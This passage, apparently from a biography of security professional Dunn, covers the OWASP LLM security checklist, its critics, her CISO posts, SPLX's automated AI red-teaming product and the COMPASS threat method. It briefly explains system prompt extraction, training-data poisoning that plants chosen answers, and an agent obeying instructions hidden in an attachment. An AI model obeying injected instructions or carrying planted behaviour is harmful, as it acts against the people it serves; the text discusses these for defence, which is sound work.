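Van der Veer's group runs the OWASP AI Exchange, a separate project that collects security guidance for all kinds of AI and works with standards bodies. In its list of 83 contributors, OWASP credits Dunn with "Community management in the initial phase". Others are credited for particular topics, such as testing or copyright, so her job was probably to organise people. Contributors can edit their own entries, so the wording may be Dunn's.

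### Reception

The warmest praise for the checklist came from inside OWASP. Sotiropoulos, who contributed to the checklist, told Infosecurity Magazine that it was a milestone in the organisation's work on AI. In its history of the project, OWASP, which published the checklist, calls it an essential tool for CISOs.

Outsiders had more mixed opinions. ReversingLabs, which sells software security products, asked several of them about version 1.0. Shing-hon Lau, an AI security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, agreed that a checklist helps people avoid overlooking the obvious in a system as complex as an LLM. But he found this one hard to use, because its items range from establishing a good culture to checking whether a particular rule applies, and many were "non-actionable or difficult to action". His criticism fits parts of the checklist. The six boxes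 under business cases are possible uses for an LLM, such as a better customer experience, rather than tasks to complete, and the two under retrieval-augmented generation are links to articles.

Chris Romeo, who runs the threat-modelling company Devici, thought security teams needed such a list but disliked that it phrased threats as questions, which people find easy to skip. Romeo would replace the checklist's question about how attackers might speed up their attacks on employees with a short story about an attacker who uses AI to personalise a phishing email, so that an employee is more likely to click the link. His criticism is fair because the document is for executives, who may never have seen such an attack.

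Chris Hughes, president of the digital services company Aquia, was more favourable. His Resilient Cyber newsletter article, *OWASP LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist*, calls the checklist "a concise and quick resource", and he wrote about it again in *CISO Perspective* (Hughes, 2024). But he told ReversingLabs that companies would struggle to decide which items to do first, and to get time from lawyers and compliance staff who might not understand the technology. Hughes was not on the checklist team, so his approval counts for more than Sotiropoulos's, though the two articles and the interview are all one person's opinion.

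There is little evidence that organisations used the checklist. Dunn said on the podcast that security people had told her their developers were bringing it to them, but this cannot be checked. OWASP's own AI Exchange lists it among the references in *General controls*. Evidence that organisations used the Top 10 is better and came much sooner. The US Department of Health and Human Services cited it in a July 2023 advisory, before version 1.0 was out.

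## Dunn's posts and OWASP roles since 2024, from interviews, speaker pages and team lists

### Brand Engagement Network

Brand Engagement Network, a company listed on Nasdaq, filed its annual report on 1 April 2024, six weeks after version 1.0 of the checklist came out. US listed companies must explain in their annual reports how they manage security risks and what expertise the people in charge have. The company credits its CISO with over 23 years in cybersecurity, expertise in the CIS Controls (a standard list of security measures) and experience on the core team of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. Board Cybersecurity, a website that tracks such filings, reproduces the passage in *Brand Engagement Network Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2024).

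The unnamed CISO in the filing is almost certainly Dunn. Her next employer, SplxAI (2025), introduced her as the former CISO of Brand Engagement Network. She was on the Top 10's core team by October 2023, and one of her certifications is in those same controls. The 23 years also fit if the company counted from 2001, when she joined HP, though her first job there was in competitor research on printers rather than security.

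In an interview, Dunn said she had been CISO of a company that made chatbots for businesses, and was writing a playbook for AI red teaming, or attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. She didn't name the company, but the filing helps identify it. Brand Engagement Network sold AI assistants and human-like avatars that talk to a business's customers, and none of her other known employers fits the description.

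Her duties there were more like her duties at Blue Cross than those of a part-time consultant. She and the chief information and data officer hired staff, prepared for incidents and reported to the board. They also approved security budgets, subject to the chief financial officer's agreement.

Brand Engagement Network wanted healthcare customers. On 9 May 2024 it announced in a press release, *BEN Achieves HIPAA Compliance for Healthcare AI Assistants*, that an outside auditor had found its platform compliant with HIPAA, the US law that protects health information. It said this showed that its assistants met "the highest requirements" for handling patient data. Dunn separates compliance from security, as she had with Pettit. "HIPAA is the base. That's not security," she said in *AI in Healthcare*, a podcast interview published by the AI security company Alice in summer 2026. This time she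 compared an audit to a restaurant inspection, in which the inspector sees the kitchen on only one day every six months.

### The 2025 and 2026 editions of the Top 10

OWASP published the 2025 edition of its Top 10 for LLMs in November 2024. Dunn and the security consultant Rock Lambros explained the changes on an ITSPmagazine podcast, *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*. The podcast described her as an AI and cybersecurity consultant and adjunct professor, so she had probably left Brand Engagement Network by then.

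One new entry they discussed was system prompt leakage. A system prompt is the set of instructions a developer gives an LLM before anyone uses it, such as "answer only questions about our products". Users can often get the LLM to reveal it. That does little harm if the prompt contains only instructions, but some developers also include passwords or rules about who may see what. The remedy is to keep passwords elsewhere and have ordinary software enforce the rules, because users can't persuade it to ignore them.

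Lambros and Dunn also covered the supply chain, meaning the models, data and software a company gets from others. Dunn returned to this with Alice when they discussed open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An attacker who tampers with a model's training data can make it give chosen answers to certain questions, and Dunn said it was "mathematically impossible" to know what had gone into a model. That is a little too strong, because tests find some planted behaviour, though they can't rule out more. She also said she wouldn't be comfortable running a Chinese model. Her example was a report of hidden back doors in networking equipment, which is a reason to be wary of some suppliers but is weak evidence about models.

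Dunn was blunter about prompt injection than OWASP had been in 2023. She called it "unsolvable" until developers redesign the systems around LLMs, and compared blocking individual attacks to whack-a-mole.

The next edition came out in August 2026, but it is unclear whether Dunn worked on it. She was publicly explaining the 2025 edition more than a year after the first edition came out, and she could have done the same for the 2026 edition without writing any of it.

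### SPLX

Dunn has said that she met the founders of SPLX, also called SplxAI, through the checklist. The company, founded in 2023, sold automated AI red teaming. On 26 March 2025 it announced $7 million in seed funding and Dunn's appointment as CISO. She was to lead development of its product for governance, risk and compliance, which involves setting rules for a company's technology, assessing risks and showing auditors that the company meets its obligations. Dunn had already worked on this subject as a volunteer through the checklist, which covers it for LLMs.

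SecurityWeek's *People on the Move* (2025) reported the appointment that week and listed her earlier posts at Brand Engagement Network, BreachQuest, Blue Cross and HP. It omits Shadowscape and her consultancy, QuarkIQ, which is consistent with these being smaller or advisory roles, though short biographies often leave things out. The press reports rely on the company's announcement, but the appointment is not in doubt.

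SPLX's software used text, images and speech to attack a customer's chatbot or AI agent (an AI system that uses tools and accounts to carry out tasks), and reported which attacks worked. It could also simulate ordinary users, because a chatbot can go wrong when nobody is attacking it. In *Continuous Security Testing for AI Assistants and Agents*, SplxAI offered tests in more than 20 languages and said it could match the results to published security frameworks. A customer could also run the tests automatically whenever its developers changed their software.

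The company also gave away a tool, Agentic Radar, that reads an agent's code without running it, maps which tools the agent can use, and points out connections that have no safeguard. According to SecurityWeek's *SplxAI Raises $7 Million for AI Security Platform*, the funding round brought the company's total funding to $9 million.

In one announcement, SPLX described Dunn as the former CISO of Brand Engagement Network and named that company as a customer. She may therefore have used SPLX's product, or helped choose it, before she joined SPLX. The connection with OWASP also had some commercial value, as SPLX displayed "OWASP contributors" beside its security certifications on its website.

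Zscaler, a large cloud security company, announced its purchase of SPLX on 3 November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zscaler acquires Splx to enhance AI app inspection and protection* (2025). It planned to add SPLX's red teaming and governance tools to its own products, along with software that finds the AI systems a company is running. The companies didn't disclose the terms, according to CRN's *Zscaler Acquires SPLX To Boost AI Security, Governance*. Some of SPLX's founding team had previously worked at Zscaler. The sale came just over seven months after Dunn's appointment, when her governance product was still quite new.

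### Advice on AI agents

While at SPLX, Dunn advised companies that use AI agents to do four things:

- Plan for the worst incident first.
- List every agent and what it can reach.
- Give each agent the least access it needs.
- Test continuously.

Starting with the worst incident makes a company consider how much damage an agent could do before anyone stopped it. Dunn told Alice that security teams fear much the same things as they did before AI, but that AI had changed "the speed and the blast radius", meaning how fast a failure happens and how far the damage spreads. A clerk who misunderstands an instruction might delete a few records before a colleague notices, while an agent with the same account could delete thousands in a minute. A company that has thought about this beforehand will know who can switch the agent off and whether the records are backed up.

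Shadow AI can include agents, and a company can't restrict agents it doesn't know about. Once it has listed them, it can check whether each one needs permission to delete, pay or send. Limiting access is also OWASP's main advice against prompt injection.

Continuous testing matters because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. Dunn asked Alice what should count as a pass: getting close to the same answer after five runs, or after ten? The arithmetic shows how much the number matters. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

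- chance of missing the weakness in *n* attempts = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attack works 2% of the time, a tester who tries it ten times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it succeed. The tester would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, while a criminal can keep trying until it works. Nobody wants to run that many attempts by hand for each of hundreds of attacks, and the results may no longer hold after the next model update.

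SPLX sold this kind of testing, so Dunn had a commercial reason to recommend it. Her advice to list every agent also suited the company, which had software for finding AI systems. But the checklist already recommended an inventory of AI tools, incident rehearsals and AI red teaming in February 2024, more than a year before she joined SPLX, so she did not adopt the advice as a sales pitch when she took the job. The company's claim that manual testing costs five times as much as automated testing deserves more caution, because its announcement gives no calculation. For a small company with one simple agent, an afternoon of manual testing by a careful employee might be enough.

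### COMPASS

OWASP's Threat Defense COMPASS is a spreadsheet and a method for deciding which AI threats an organisation should deal with first. The checklist had left that choice to its readers, as Chris Hughes pointed out.

OWASP's *Threat Defense COMPASS 1.0* describes a single dashboard for threats, vulnerabilities, defences and mitigations. It covers AI products the organisation already uses (such as Microsoft Copilot), AI projects it is still considering, and outsiders who attack with AI tools. The earlier checklist covered much of the same material, but it gave readers boxes to tick, which all look equally urgent.

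A security team copies the spreadsheet and works through it using the instructions in OWASP's *Threat Defense COMPASS RunBook* (2025). The team records what could happen, which weakness would allow it, which defenses are already in place and what else could be done. The table shows how this might look at a fictional medical billing company.

| Threat | Vulnerability | Existing defence | Possible mitigation |
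|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal clones the finance chief's voice and orders a payment | Staff accept payment orders by telephone | A limit on single payments | Call back on a known number |
| An employee's AI assistant turns up salary files | Shared folders are open to everyone | A staff rule against looking | Correct the folder permissions |
| A planned agent obeys instructions hidden in an attachment | The agent could change claims on its own | None | Have a person approve each change |

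The company might start with the phone calls, because criminals can already make them and calling back costs almost nothing. The planned agent has the weakest defences, but nobody has built it yet, so the team can make human approval a condition of the project. The order would change if the agent went live. OWASP intends teams to go through the spreadsheet more than once. Like a FAIR estimate, the ranking depends on the team's own guesses.

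OWASP dated both the instructions and the training video 10 September 2025. Its page for the video, Dunn's *Introduction* (2025), lists her as "CISO & COMPASS Lead". SC Media also credits her with creating COMPASS, but in a biography that she or her employer probably supplied. Elevate, a consultancy outside OWASP, published a guide to the method, *OWASP GenAI Security*. This suggests that Elevate thought the method worth explaining to customers, but it doesn't show how many organisations have used it.

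### Knowtion Health

Dunn's most recent known post is CISO at Knowtion Health, which pursues payment for hospitals from insurers that have denied or delayed claims. She previously protected the records of an insurer, Blue Cross.

The RSA Conference, a large security industry event, gave this title on its speaker page in June 2026, and Alice gave it that summer. Neither source is Knowtion Health itself, and Dunn may have supplied both biographies. The Alice interview is still good evidence, because she talks in some detail about her current work at a healthcare organisation. SC Media's page still listed her at SPLX in May 2026, but it was probably out of date, because Zscaler had bought SPLX six months earlier. She must have changed jobs between November 2025 and June 2026, but it is unknown whether the sale had anything to do with it.

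| Post | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| CISO, Brand Engagement Network | By April 2024 | By March 2025 |
| CISO, SPLX | March 2025 | Between November 2025 and June 2026 |
| CISO, Knowtion Health | By June 2026 | Still in post in summer 2026 |

Dunn told Alice that her organisation never receives doctors' notes, and that it has tried to reduce the amount of patient data it handles by using synthetic data. A program generates invented records that follow the patterns in real ones. Developers can then build and test software without using patients' files, and a thief who steals the test data gets nothing of value. Dunn said this had produced "some great success stories" but gave no figures. However, a program that follows the real records too closely can reproduce one of them, especially if the patient has a rare disease.

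She also thought that HIPAA protects the wrong things. Names and addresses are protected although they are often public, and a company may have to report a breach when only the code for an operation has leaked. For most people, she said, such a leak "doesn't really matter". She wanted the law to separate sensitive data from very sensitive data, such as records of mental health or addiction treatment. The intruder at Blue Cross of Idaho in 2019 had seen procedure codes together with patients' names, which may well have mattered to a patient treated for addiction. Her proposal allows for such cases, but somebody would have to decide which codes are very sensitive, and patients would disagree.

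She was also dissatisfied with how companies apply their own rules. Healthcare companies worry that an AI note taker will record patient information in an internal meeting, she said, but none seems to have a rule against joining someone else's meeting where a note taker is running. Although she started a governance checklist, she was doubtful about AI governance in general. When people bring it up, she said, her reaction is "mm, I don't know." She said the legal system was never built to move at the speed of technology.

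### AI Cyber Advisors and OWASP

The contributor list of OWASP's AI Exchange also links Dunn to AI Cyber Advisors, which it names beside Boise State University, with no title or dates. AI Cyber Advisors sounds like a consultancy, which would fit her billing as a consultant around the time of the 2025 Top 10. She may have run it then, or may still run it alongside her job. The entry credits her only with work from the Exchange's early days, so she could easily have written the entry years ago and forgotten about it.

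Her current role in the wider OWASP GenAI Security Project is also uncertain. In August 2026 OWASP's website still listed her as the lead of COMPASS, but that was in the credit for the 2025 training video. Alice's biography is somewhat better evidence, because it names her new employer and describes her in the present tense as leading COMPASS. The interviewer also credited her with work on a process for responding to AI security incidents. In December 2026 OWASP's core-team page listed eight people, not including her. The page may be incomplete, and someone can lead one of the project's tools without being on the core team, so her absence from the page is not evidence that she has left.
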